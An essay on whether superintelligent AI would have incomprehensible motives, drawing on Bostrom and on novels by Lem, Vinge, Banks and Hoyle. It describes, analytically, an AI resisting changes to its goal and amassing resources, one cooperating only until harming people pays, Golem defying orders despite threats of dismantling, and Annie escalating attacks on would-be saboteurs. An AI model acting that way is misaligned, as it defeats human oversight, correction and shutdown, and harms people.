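# Incomprehensible motives of superintelligent beings in fiction, and whether advanced AI would have them

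## What it would mean for a mind's motives to be incomprehensible

Science fiction has many beings far more intelligent than people whose purposes nobody can work out. The best known may be the planet-wide ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961), which scientists study for generations without learning what it wants. Some people expect very capable artificial intelligence (AI) to be like that. The question is whether a mind much more capable than ours, and built differently, would want things that we could not model.

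The usual word for such a mind is *superintelligence*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not qualify, because it was good at only one thing. The scientific community can do things that no one person could, but it does not qualify either, because it is not a single intellect and nobody can have a conversation with it.

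An agent can want something as a *final goal*, for its own sake, or as an *instrumental goal*, because it helps with something else. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) describes everything else an agent does as "tailored toward" its final goals. Most visible behaviour serves instrumental goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of tax returns, which people fill in to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things, not because they have a drive to do so. A visitor who mistook filling in tax returns for a final goal would find human beings very strange.

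Bostrom also gives the main reason to expect machines to have strange motives. An alien would presumably have evolved, so it would be unsurprising if it cared about food, injury or its offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Strange motives are not necessarily incomprehensible, though. People use "incomprehensible" for at least five different situations, and in most of them an observer can still predict a good deal.

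### Five situations

In a case of *opaque means*, observers know an agent's goal but cannot foresee the actions that will serve it. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, gives the example of a passenger whose local friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict the turns but is very confident that the car will reach the airport. Programmers of chess computers are in the same position. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue, so its programmers had to give up foreseeing the moves, though they still knew that the moves would lead towards a win. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, has an entry on this state of mind called *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The term means being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being confident of the result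 it will reach.

The gap can be wider than in chess. People in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house would have understood why someone might run river water over nearby surfaces. They would also have recognised that an air-conditioned room was cool, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a sketch of an air conditioner would have meant nothing to them, because they lacked the facts that explain why it works.

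An *unknown goal* is one that could be stated in ordinary human terms but that the observers do not know. A neighbour who carries a ladder into the garden at five every morning has a reason, probably an ordinary one. Observers who don't know the reason can still predict a fair amount from what they see, such as that the neighbour will replace the ladder if it breaks. LessWrong's entry describes a hypothetical in which people find a huge alien machine. They could tell from its hard metal pipes and superconducting cables that it moved electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

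An *alien goal* is one that observers can state and understand but that no human would hold. For example, dogs like to roll in dead fish. Few owners see the appeal, but they can predict the behaviour and shorten the lead on a beach. The paperclip maximiser, the standard AI example, is a purer case and is discussed more fully below.

An *inexpressible goal* is incomprehensible in the strict sense that no description using concepts humans have, or could acquire, would capture it. A dog watching its owner do the tax return may learn to predict a walk after an hour at the desk, but no rewording of "tax" will explain the purpose to it. A goal is less likely to be inexpressible to people than to dogs, because people acquire new concepts all the time. The 11th-century householders, for example, could have learned how an air conditioner works. Unfamiliar internal machinery doesn't necessarily make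 a goal inexpressible either. Bostrom allows that someone might build a very intelligent system with nothing in it that corresponds to human beliefs or desires, and that such a system might still pursue any goal, including one that fits in a short sentence.

The last case is the *absent goal*, where the behaviour serves no goal, though observers may read one into it. Bostrom's example is "My car really didn't want to start this morning". Knowing the causes of such behaviour and how often things break helps to predict it. An absent goal can be hard to distinguish from opaque means up close, and LessWrong's entry illustrates the difference with a chess example. A weak player assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make next, and a second program, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both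 programs, but the forecast of who wins is completely different. If Deep Blue makes a bizarre move, it has probably found an advantage, whereas a bizarre move from RandomBlue is a blunder to exploit. An observer can therefore infer very little from surprise alone about whether a behaviour serves a goal.

### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In Bostrom's 2003 version, a well-meaning team creates it through a mistake in designing the goal system, and it turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. This goal appeals to no one, but it is about as easy to understand as a goal can be. From a one-sentence statement of it, a person can work out that the machine would resist attempts to change its goal, since a changed machine would make fewer paperclips, and would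 want to become more intelligent, since that would help it make more.

Some of the inferences are less obvious, but people can still follow them. Bostrom argues that a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips might go on gathering resources without limit after the 32nd, if doing so had no downside for it, to check repeatedly that it had made 32 and made them to specification.

How easily people could discover such a machine's goal depends on how the machine came by it. Many readers assume that somebody instructed it to make paperclips, in which case people could read the goal in the instructions. According to GreaterWrong's encyclopedia entry *Squiggle Maximizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist it credits with the first mention of the idea, instead imagined that people would try to give the machine one goal, but its internal processes would settle on another that looks arbitrary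 from outside. People would not know this goal at first, and could learn that it was alien only by studying the machine.

Being able to state a goal may not be enough to understand it. Elizabeth Anscombe held that we can make sense of someone's wanting a thing only if we know in what respect they see it as desirable, and, as Bond quotes her in *On Desiring the Desirable*, the good in question "must really be one of the many forms of good". Wanting endless paperclips for no further reason would seem to fail that test, which gives us some reason to doubt that a machine with this goal "wants" paperclips in the sense in which people want things. But someone who accepts Anscombe's view entirely can still predict where the machine will build its factories, and for most questions about AI, people need that kind of prediction.

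### A desert full of towers

Suppose a machine is crossing a desert and leaving thousands of identical, evenly spaced towers behind it. SF Encyclopedia's *Macrostructures* says that vast constructions whose purpose people can only guess at are an unfailingly popular theme of science fiction. All five diagnoses would fit the first photograph of the towers.

If the machine's owners have published its goal, say to supply a distant town with water, the towers are an opaque means to a known end. People can check whether water reaches the town without understanding the towers. If years pass and none arrives, they have reason to suspect that the published goal may not be the machine's real one.

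Without any such document, the goal is unknown, and it makes sense to look for physical evidence. One real example is Monte Sierpe in southern Peru, a band of about 5,200 aligned holes that runs for 1.5 kilometres. Guesses about its purpose have included defence, storage, gardening and capturing fog. *Mysterious holes in the Andes may have been an ancient marketplace* (University of Sydney, 2025) describes how a team mapped the site by drone and analysed soil from the holes. The soil held maize pollen and traces of reeds used for baskets, so people had probably brought goods there. The map showed number patterns in the layout like those of an Inca knotted-string accounting device from the same valley, and the site lies near a junction of old roads. The team now favours the explanation that the site began as a barter market and later became a place for keeping accounts. This is not certain,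 but a few simple observations gave it considerable support without anyone having to ask the builders.

Similar digging around the towers might uncover cables that carry a signal, in which case the towers are instrumental and the next step is to find out who is listening. It might instead show that the towers are empty, with no cables and nothing going in or out. If the machine also rebuilds every tower that falls, and gives up fuel and spare parts to put up one more, it becomes plausible that it simply wants towers. We could test this by giving the machine a better way to send a signal. It would then stop building towers if it only needed them as antennas, but continue if they were its final goal.

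Regular spacing, however, is weak evidence of purpose. In north-eastern Brazil, some 200 million conical mounds, each about 2.5 metres tall and on average 20 metres from the next, cover an area the size of Great Britain. *Vast 4000-year-old termite population persists in NE Brazil* reports that hundreds of mounds cut open by road-builders contained shapeless soil with no chambers. The mounds are waste soil from tunnels that termites dig to reach fallen leaves. Termites from neighbouring mounds did not fight when tested, while those from 50 kilometres apart fought at once, so rivalry between mounds could not explain the spacing. *Spatial Pattern Enhances Ecosystem Functioning in an African Savanna*, however, attributes equally regular mounds in Kenya to rival colonies dividing up the foraging ground. The desert towers might, like the Brazilian mounds, be a by-product with no purpose of their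 own, left by mining that does have one.

The machine might also be stuck in a loop. The psychologist William James suggested testing for this with an obstacle, in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes. Iron filings drawn to a magnet stay pressed against a card that blocks them, while Romeo finds a way around a wall to reach Juliet. If a tower-building machine meets a trench and keeps driving into it, it is probably following a fixed routine. If it builds a bridge, it is aiming at something, although we can't tell from the bridge what that is.

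The inexpressible goal is the hardest to establish. Suppose the machine crosses every trench and now and then demolishes a tower that no instrument can distinguish from its neighbours. Each proposed explanation works for a month and then fails. This would fit a goal beyond human concepts, but it would fit equally well a goal that nobody has thought of yet, and no number of failed guesses can rule that out. The evidence would be somewhat stronger if a computer model predicted the demolitions accurately and every attempt to put its workings into words lost that accuracy. Even then, nothing could quite confirm the diagnosis, because someone might still find a good explanation that refuted it.

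### What each diagnosis leaves people able to do

Distinguishing these situations matters in practice because a precaution that suits one may be useless in another. When a machine's means are opaque, checking each step in advance is hopeless, and banning particular steps may not help much. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* warns that a capable planner barred from one strategy will tend to switch to the nearest one that isn't barred. People therefore have to get the goal right before the machine starts. If the goal is good, opaque means may be no threat. People already hire experts to do things they would not have thought of themselves.

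People can't appeal to shared values when a machine's goal is alien, but they may still be able to bargain, since they know what it would accept. The machine's good conduct is also a poor guide to how it will act later. Bostrom describes an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi and cooperates with people for as long as that yields more digits. Its behaviour would change abruptly once harming people yielded more. People who know the goal can at least work out which circumstances to avoid. If they don't know it, they have good reason to stall for time, because investigation may well succeed, as it did in Peru.

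If a system's goal is inexpressible, investigation will not reveal it, and the only precautions left are those that work whatever the goal is, such as keeping the system's resources small, keeping the means to switch it off, or not building it. These precautions require large sacrifices, which is one reason not to conclude early that a goal is inexpressible. The other is that this conclusion gives people an excuse to stop looking.

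If a mind has no goals, its failures call for the methods of accident prevention. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested how far this describes real systems by giving AI models the same tasks at least 30 times each. They split the errors into bias, meaning the same mistake every time, and variance, meaning a different outcome from one attempt to the next. Variance made up a larger share of the errors the longer the models spent reasoning or acting. Bigger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were as inconsistent as smaller models or more so. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number, but they note that this is impractical for actions that can't be undone.

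Their result is easy to overinterpret. A model whose answers scatter may still have a goal, just as a poor archer whose arrows scatter is still aiming at something. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers worry that consistent error would dominate where developers had specified the training objective badly. The models they tested date from 2025 and are well behind the current ones.

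These were language models, as are most of the AI systems in the relevant experiments and incidents. A developer makes a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the developer adjusts a large neural network until it is good at predicting the next fragment of text in a vast body of mostly human writing. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and the developer adjusts the network further to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

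The two stages affect goals differently. Systems that predict well tend to make similar predictions. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, observes that almost any system good at predicting a webcam's view of the sky will expect blue, grey or black, and never plaid. Hägele and colleagues hold that a language model does not optimise for anything before reinforcement learning. If they are right, any final goals the model has come mainly from reinforcement learning, but those goals form in a network that has already learned to predict what people write about their own motives.

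## What the novels and stories show

Many novels and stories are about minds whose motives nobody can work out. They describe at length what the human characters see and try, so we can read them much as a doctor reads a case report, asking what the observers managed to record, what they tried, what defeated them, and which of the five situations that leaves. Because novelists invent their cases, a diagnosis tells us what an author imagined and nothing directly about real minds. It is still useful, because most of these books are not about goals beyond human understanding, though readers tend to remember them that way.

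### The ocean on Solaris

When the psychologist Kris Kelvin arrives at the research station above Solaris, scientists have spent about a century studying the planet's ocean, which may be a single organism. The science fiction review site SFcrowsnest describes the results as "libraries of taxonomy and no understanding whatsoever".

The taxonomy has some value. Researchers have sorted the ocean's gigantic structures into kinds, such as the mimoids, which copy nearby objects, and the symmetriads, which grow and then collapse violently. They have also learned that the ocean somehow corrects the planet's orbit, which ought to be unstable because Solaris circles two suns. This is the closest thing in the novel to a purpose that anyone could test. But the researchers can't infer much about the ocean's motives from it, since a thermostat also holds a temperature steady and has no wishes.

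Simons (2021), in *A Philosophy of First Contact*, quotes the account in *Solaris* of the first experiments on the ocean. Researchers lowered electronic apparatus into the ocean, which rebuilt parts of it. The recorders then produced masses of signals that nobody could analyse. Sometimes the instruments almost exploded and sometimes they registered nothing, and no researcher ever got the same result twice. When two tests give different results, researchers normally look for what changed between them. Here the ocean might have changed, the apparatus certainly had, and the ocean might have taken the first test as a message that needed no second reply. The researchers couldn't hold any of these factors steady while they varied the others.

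Responses that can't be reproduced would stop almost any science, but they aren't a sign of strange motives. Simons opens with the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's remark that shy birds, undercover agents and people who are easily bored would not cooperate with a test of reproducible effects either. A person who heard the same question every morning for a century would presumably stop giving the same answer.

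Kelvin made his name with one of the few suggestive findings about the ocean. *Stanislaw Lem's Fantastic Ocean* (Geier, 1992) describes how he compared discharges in the ocean with activity in the human brain for his thesis, and found a striking resemblance to the patterns that accompany despair, pleasure and pain. Newspapers then called the ocean a despairing jelly. Nobody could say whether the resemblance meant anything, and the researchers' other comparisons explained no more. They called it an ocean, a brain and a protoplasmic machine, although they knew it was none of these.

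Geier also discusses a school visit to a Solaris institute, during which a girl of about fourteen asks what the whole thing is for. None of the scientists present, including Kelvin, can answer. Following the psychologist Klaus Holzkamp, Geier argues that the question is a mistake. People see purposes in the things around them because human work put purposes there, and since no human work went into the ocean, it has no meaning for people to find. This seems too strong. No human work went into a spider's web either, yet a child can find out what it is for by waiting for a fly. The researchers on Solaris have never seen any result follow the ocean's constructions regularly enough to look like their purpose.

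Then the ocean does something that plainly concerns people. After the crew bombards it with X-rays, each crew member receives a visitor, a living copy of someone from a closely guarded memory. Kelvin's is Harey, the partner whose suicide he blames himself for. The visitors could be a gift, an experiment, a punishment or a reflex. One character suggests, in a passage that Geier quotes, that the ocean took whatever was most deeply imprinted in each mind without knowing what it meant to that person. People would be doing the same if they learned how to build a symmetriad in every detail and threw one into the ocean without knowing what it was for. If so, we can at least rule out punishment, because punishing people requires knowing what hurts them.

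The novel ends without reaching a conclusion. In the summary by EBSCO, a reference publisher, Harey's copy tricks Kelvin so that she can submit to a device that destroys her, and he then has little left to do but try to make sense of it all. Kelvin proposes imagining a sick and despairing god, but despair is a human motive, and it was already in his thesis.

The older English text of *Solaris* was translated from a French translation, as Brians warns students, so single words are weak evidence for an interpretation. But the plot is enough to show how hard it would be to recognize an incomprehensible motive. Everything the researchers record would fit an ocean with a goal beyond human concepts, one with a goal that nobody has guessed, or one with no goal that forms symmetriads as a pond forms ice. Lem said he wanted to portray something human concepts could not capture, but his characters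 observe nothing that would confirm this.

### A letter that nobody can read

In Lem's novel *His Master's Voice*, physicists detect a stream of neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, and it seems to carry a signal. Scientists gather in Nevada to decode it. The source may have been there for a billion years or more. Centauri Dreams' *Voice of the (SF) Master* points out that people found the signal by chance, and only after they had built sophisticated neutrino detectors.

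The scientists manage to make a substance from one fragment of the signal, which is further than anyone on Solaris ever got. Kirkus Reviews describes it as a "pseudo-living jelly" that sustains itself by nuclear reactions, and its makers call it Frog Eggs. According to Liberal Culture, two groups produce it in slightly different forms, and the second group names its version the Lord of Flies. The groups must have read something in the signal correctly, since they both made nearly the same substance from it.

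After that, Frog Eggs turns out to be useless as a weapon, and they learn nothing more from the signal. The narrator, a mathematician named Peter Hogarth, blames "the myth of our cognitive universality", the belief that people are ready to take in any information, however foreign its source. He compares the people on the project to a savage who warms himself at a fire of burning books and thinks he has made good use of them. He says the message was like the plan of a cathedral sent to australopithecines, early relatives of ours with brains not much bigger than a chimpanzee's.

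Hogarth's comparisons are about the contents of the message, but an unreadable letter can still have an ordinary purpose. Someone who finds a letter in an unknown script will still guess that the writer wanted it to be read. According to EBSCO, Hogarth ends up clinging, without great confidence, to the theory that a benevolent higher civilisation is sending out a life signal. Others on the project have their own theories, and EBSCO treats the number and variety of them as a reason to suspect that the scientists will never know much for certain.

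That may be so, but it suggests that the senders' goal is unknown rather than inexpressible. If it were inexpressible, we would expect people to run out of theories that fit, but this project has plenty of theories and too little evidence to choose between them. Simons goes further and says it remains unclear whether there was a message at all, in which case there may have been no goal. Kirkus Reviews, however, credits Hogarth with showing that there was a message.

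The australopithecines are a better analogy for an inexpressible goal, since no amount of teaching would have made them understand what a cathedral is for. But Hogarth has no evidence that people are that far below the senders, and some evidence that they aren't. People made something that works from part of the message, while australopithecines given the plans for a cathedral couldn't have built any part of it.

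In *Fiasco*, another of Lem's novels, a planet's inhabitants are reluctant to talk to an expedition, and the expedition's aggression seems enough to explain why. As Simons summarises the plot, the expedition tries to get an answer by projecting giant messages onto the planet's clouds and making its moon implode. It then sends down an ambassador and threatens to bomb the surface if he fails to report back in time. He finds only mounds like termite hills, realises too late that these are the inhabitants, and loses track of the time, and the ship carries out its threat.

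### Golem XIV, which explains itself

Golem XIV's motives ought to be easier to understand than those of a silent mind, because it talks at length. In *Imaginary Magnitude*, Lem presents the machine's story as a set of documents from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Golem spends its later years. The documents are a foreword by a scientist named Irving Creve, a page of instructions for visitors, two lectures by Golem, and an afterword that a colleague of Creve's adds in 2047.

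Golem is one of a series of computers on which the United States spends 276 billion dollars, intending them to be its supreme military strategists. To keep them loyal, the builders give them values such as the national interest, the principles of the Constitution and obedience to the President. They build these in at the level of an animal's urges instead of teaching them as ethics, which a clever machine might argue with, on the theory that a man may change his outlook on life but can't decide to get rid of his sexual drive. A Professor Patch objects that a sufficiently advanced computer may still come to question every principle built into it, and that if it can't oppose an order directly it will find a way round. Officials ridicule him. A later machine with "unimpeachable morals" passes its tests for subversion, and the public stops worrying.

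At one of its first meetings about the annual plans for nuclear attack, Golem XIV tells the assembled experts that it has no interest in the supremacy of Pentagon doctrine or in America's position in the world. It keeps to this when they threaten to dismantle it. The Army has also secretly built a rival machine. A general tries to assault that machine after it tells a congressional hearing that geopolitical problems are insignificant compared with ontological ones (questions about what exists), and that the best guarantee of peace is universal disarmament.

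The builders failed completely to give the machines the goals they wanted, but everyone in the room must have found the resulting goals fairly easy to understand, because many people would also rather do philosophy than plan wars.

The instructions for visitors give the strongest support to a more mysterious reading. The first, reproduced on Lem's official site, Lem.pl, tells newcomers that Golem has neither personality nor character in any sense they would intuitively grasp. It may act as if it had both, but that results from its intentions, which are "largely unknown to us". The third instruction, which is less often remembered, says the best way to explain Golem's behaviour is to accept that it cares about truth, in the old scholastic sense of a match between the mind and the thing. So the people who know Golem best offer a working theory of its intentions, even though they admit they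 don't know them.

The theory leaves much of Golem's behavior unexplained. Golem sometimes changes the topic of a session, ignores questions or ends the meeting without a word. Indicators above the moderator's seat show how much power Golem is drawing and what fraction of it is taking part, usually between a tenth and a hundredth. The instructions warn against reading much into them, since a sudden surge usually means that Golem has started work with another research group. Golem also decides which guests may come and which must keep silent. Creve's team thought at first that it was discriminating against scholars of the humanities, but its later choices didn't fit that pattern, and it refuses to give its criteria. Golem, by contrast, can model a guest and predict what that person will think and say a good while later.

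Even the team disagree about what Golem wants from them. One member, Richard Popp, thinks Golem has no interest in people because it can learn nothing essential from them. Creve thinks people interest it a great deal, but as a species rather than as individuals. The only trait he finds it shares with human beings is curiosity.

Golem says it has no love and does not want any. It says it could be a person if it chose, but a fixed personality would limit it to a narrow range of questions. Lem said that writing the lecture led him to conclude that a brain can exist apart from a personality. Golem complains that people first took it for something human and then, when it didn't fit, began to suspect it of "unimaginable motives" for hiding its real nature. It also says that there are levels of intelligence above the human one, separated by "zones of silence" in which a growing mind stops working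 in its old way and may never start working in a new one. Golem got through the first zone more by luck than by good judgment. It is putting off the next because each route upwards closes off many others.

On this evidence, Golem's methods are harder to understand than its motives. It wants to know more, and accepts considerable risk to itself to do so. Its audience can understand that wish but has no idea how to rebuild a mind from the inside.

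Golem also gives the best argument in any of these books for doubting that diagnosis. It says that when the gap between two minds becomes enormous, the stronger can no longer tell the weaker anything about the matters that are critical to it. Simplifying those matters would make them meaningless, and the stronger mind, knowing this, is inclined to stay silent. If so, the plan that Golem described may be a version simplified for humans. The afterword gives this some support by reporting Golem's warning that it could not communicate through its own view of the world and would have to use ours.

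A spoof encyclopedia elsewhere in *Imaginary Magnitude* describes something closer to a demonstrated case of incomprehensibility. According to one entry, nobody can translate most of a paradox of Golem's into any human language or mathematical formalism, and there are several hundred interpretations of it. The entry is a joke, though, and the paradox is a piece of reasoning rather than a goal. The encyclopedia also describes how languages grow by shrinking long descriptions into single words, as English did with "drive-in". People gain new concepts in roughly this way, which gives some reason to think that a goal we cannot translate today might only need words we do not have yet.

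A few hours after its last lecture, at ten past two in the morning, Golem draws 90 per cent of its permitted power for nine minutes and then falls silent for good. Technicians who open it a month later find damage that most experts think was deliberate, as if to prevent its revival. Newspapers call it suicide. Creve's colleague doubts this and thinks Golem either set out on some invisible journey or met with disaster on its way up. Observers who can't follow a chess computer's moves can still see whether it won, but Golem's observers can't tell whether it succeeded, even though they know what it was attempting.

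### Honest Annie, which doesn't

The Americans built the machine Honest Annie to surpass the whole Golem series. It went through nine months of normal education, then cut itself off and stopped replying to anything. Golem tried several times to make contact and was rather disappointed with the outcome. Creve reports that Annie remains an unsolved problem even for Golem, and some of his colleagues rank people, Golem and Annie as three ascending levels of mind. Annie needs no outside electricity because it can release nuclear energy by thinking. If any character in Lem's fiction has an inexpressible goal, we might expect it to be Annie.

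Yet a series of failed attacks does teach people something about what Annie wants. A group calling itself the Humanity Salvation Squad tries to blow up both machines with a truck full of dynamite. The first time, the truck's brakes jam. Next, the radio transmitter for steering the truck breaks down. Then the two people in charge of the night's operation come down with meningitis, a back-up team is caught in a fire from an exploding gas tank, and the dynamite goes off during loading and kills four of the conspirators. A physicist in the group notices that each accident is worse than the last. When the conspirators mark the accidents on a map, they also see that each happened farther from the institute than the one before.

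Creve's colleague believes that this was Annie's work, since Golem would have been subtle enough to leave no pattern. He compares Annie to someone at a desk who waves a fly away twice, then gets up and swats it without asking what it wanted. He admits that his evidence is circumstantial. If he is right, people have worked out an instrumental goal of a mind that had long since stopped answering them. It wants to be left undisturbed, and it starts with mild measures and escalates. Its reason for wanting quiet remains unknown and may be inexpressible, but knowing the instrumental goal would still be very useful to anyone planning to live near it.

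### Visitors, servants and a creator

The aliens never appear in the Strugatsky brothers' novel *Roadside Picnic*. They came to Earth and left before anyone realised, and the places where they stopped, called Zones, contain objects that defy known physics. Smugglers called stalkers take the objects out and sell them. Some prove useful, but one scientist suspects that people are mostly hammering nails with microscopes. Hogarth makes much the same point about the burning books.

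The same scientist offers the explanation that gives the book its title. In the passage that Simons quotes, a group of young people stop their car by a meadow, light a fire, play music and drive off in the morning. The animals creep out of hiding and find oil, spark plugs, apple cores and a monkey wrench. A picnic is a very ordinary goal, and the reader understands it at once. The animals cannot, and the scene is sometimes used as a model for motives beyond our own grasp. But it really suggests that the visitors' reasons had nothing to do with us, so no amount of study would find a message in the litter. That leaves their goal unknown. The objects they left may serve no purpose, like the termites' waste soil in Brazil.

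In H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936), creatures called shoggoths rebel against their makers, but the story never gives the shoggoths' own account of why. Explorers in Antarctica find the ruined city of a race called the Old Ones and read the race's history from carvings on the walls. The Old Ones bred the shoggoths, huge shapeless masses that could grow whatever limbs or organs a job required, and controlled them by hypnotic suggestion. Over millions of years the shoggoths developed brains and a stubborn will of their own. They then rebelled, and the Old Ones fought a war to subdue them. People in AI have since adopted the shoggoth as an image of language models.

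In *At the Mountains of Madness*, Lovecraft gives no motive for the shoggoths' revolt against the Elder Things, who had enslaved them. The explorers learn of the revolt only from the Elder Things' murals, and slaveholders are a poor source on why their slaves rebelled. Most readers will easily supply a reason. The shoggoths also aren't presented as cleverer than people, so they seem incomprehensible mainly because of their bodies and the narrator's horror.

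Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937) comes closest to an explicit claim that a being's goal can't be put into words. The narrator leaves his body, joins with minds from more and more worlds, and eventually has a vision of the being that made the universe. This being has made many other universes, some of them toys and some failures, and it regards their creatures with cool contemplation rather than the love the narrator had hoped for. He insists that human language can't convey what he met and that he can offer only a kind of myth.

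The myth is quite easy to follow. An artist improves with practice, discards early work and doesn't much care what the materials feel. If this describes the Star Maker's goal even roughly, the goal is alien, though some would say not very alien. Otherwise, readers have learned nothing about the goal and must take the narrator's word that they can't understand it.

### Powers and Minds

Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) is set in a galaxy where the laws of nature allow greater intelligence farther from the centre. Beyond a certain boundary live the Powers, which are about as far above people as people are above animals. A discipline called Applied Theology studies them. The name is partly a joke, but the work is practical, because civilisations near the boundary trade with Powers and may not survive the contact. Applied theologists know some regularities, for instance that a Power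 usually loses interest in lesser beings before long, but they have no theory of what Powers ultimately want.

In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a human expedition wakes a hostile Power, the Blight, in an ancient archive. The Blight destroys another Power, takes over whole civilisations and uses their inhabitants as tools. Nobody learns its final goal. But when a ship escapes carrying something that might defeat it, the people on board are sure, correctly, that the Blight will come after them. They can't foresee how, so the story combines an unknown goal with opaque means.

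Iain M. Banks's Minds are superintelligent machines that run the ships and artificial worlds of a civilisation called the Culture. They hold thousands of conversations at once, and they have jokes, hobbies and quarrels. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Mind in charge of one such world was once a warship. Eight centuries after the war, light from the destruction of two stars is about to reach that world. The Mind tells a composer, in plain terms, what it did in the war, how many people it killed, and why it can't put this behind it. Most people could understand why it grieves, even though no human could do what it does in a second.

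Banks partly explains this familiarity. Civilisations in his novels normally build AIs that share some of their makers' outlook. *Look to Windward* mentions attempts to build AIs without any such cultural leaning. These AIs always Sublime immediately, which is Banks's word for leaving the material universe for a form of existence that those who remain can't examine. On this picture, AIs have motives that people can recognise because their makers put them there. People in the novel can predict with complete confidence that an AI without such motives will Sublime, but they can't question it afterwards to learn whether its goal is inexpressible or merely unknown.

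### The mind that answered

The alien in the astronomer Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud* (1957), like the one in *Solaris*, is vast, shapeless and at first indifferent to people. It is a cloud of gas that enters the solar system, slows down when it has no physical reason to, and settles around the Sun. It blocks the light, and enormous numbers of people die. At this stage its observers, like Kelvin's colleagues, cannot tell whether it is attacking, doing something else, or drifting.

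A group of scientists then notices that the cloud seems to react to their radio transmissions. They suspect it is intelligent, start sending it messages, and find that it learns English quickly. Its purposes are simple. It stopped at the Sun to take in energy. It hadn't expected to find thinking creatures on a planet, and is now willing to spare them some trouble. When governments launch nuclear missiles at it, it sends them back. Later it leaves early because a neighbouring cloud has fallen silent after announcing the answer to a deep question, and it wants to find out what happened.

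The cloud in Hoyle's *The Black Cloud* can explain its motives to humans, but not its way of thinking. Two of the scientists volunteer to learn to think as it does, and the attempt kills them both because its thoughts are too much for a human brain. Its reasons for coming, staying and leaving are simple enough to state in a few sentences. Hoyle thus separates incomprehensible thinking from incomprehensible motives, which readers of Lem can easily confuse.

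Hoyle may have made communication too easy, since his cloud talks much like a Cambridge professor. But before it replied, people had as little evidence about its goals as Kelvin's colleagues had about those of the ocean of Solaris. An observer who decided at that point that the cloud's goals were beyond human concepts would have been wrong.

None of these minds is a clear case of an inexpressible goal. Showing one would take something like the last test on the desert towers, with an accurate computer model that nobody can put into words, and no character in these books carries out such a test. The ocean, Annie, the Star Maker and the AIs that Sublime remain possible cases, but the only evidence is silence or a witness's word. Alien goals are nearly as rare. Many of the minds in these books are ones people can't read, but very few resemble the paperclip maximiser, whose goal people could easily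 understand and would find absurd.

| Mind | What observers can tell | Situation the text best supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean in *Solaris* | It steadies its orbit and copies memories | Unknown, absent or inexpressible goal, with nothing to decide between them |
| Senders in *His Master's Voice* | Part of the signal works as a recipe | Unknown goal; absent if nobody sent it |
| Golem XIV | It seeks knowledge and says so | Opaque means; perhaps a partly inexpressible goal |
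| Honest Annie | It probably stops those who threaten it | Unknown goal, possibly inexpressible |
| Visitors in *Roadside Picnic* | They came, left objects behind and went | Unknown goal |
| Shoggoths | They turned on their owners | Unknown goal, probably an ordinary one |
| Star Maker | It makes, judges and remakes universes | Alien goal; the narrator claims an inexpressible one |
| Vinge's Powers | Most lose interest; the Blight hunts threats | Unknown goal and opaque means |
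| Banks's Minds | They share much of their makers' outlook | Opaque means |
| Banks's AIs without cultural leaning | They Sublime at once | Unknown goal, possibly inexpressible |
| Hoyle's cloud | It feeds, explores and explains itself | Unknown goal until it talks, then opaque means |

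## What a story can and cannot be evidence for

These writers all had to invent minds greater than their own. Vernor Vinge ran into this problem early in his career. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee that scientists raise to human intelligence and link to a huge database. The obvious sequel would have given a human the same treatment. Vinge never wrote it, but he once tried something similar, and the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

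Campbell's point resembles the rule of thumb that no character can be smarter than its author. If an author could work out what a much cleverer character would do, the author would be that clever too. AI theorists apply the same idea to machines and call it Vinge's Principle.

Authors can partly get around the rule. They can spend a month on a reply that a character gives in a second, or invent the answer before the riddle. They can also report a character's triumph without showing the work behind it, as Lem did with Hogarth, the mathematician in *His Master's Voice*. In a 1986 interview, he called such geniuses "half-illusions" and pointed out that he never quotes the mathematics that made Hogarth famous.

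These tricks help an author write about methods that no one understands, since it is enough to say that the plan worked and nobody knew how. An author can also give a very clever character any goal the author can think of, but the tricks don't help with a goal that no human concepts capture, because the author can't write it down. The author can only leave the goal unstated and describe people failing to understand it.

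Vinge later extended Campbell's complaint to the whole genre. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge argues that technology will soon produce minds greater than ours, and that science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to run into "an opaque wall across the future" as a result. Writers had once been able to place such minds millions of years ahead, he says, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. In a later version of the essay, Vinge adds that writers have a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or for keeping them away from the plot. He seems to use such a trick himself in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where great minds can exist only far from the centre of the galaxy.

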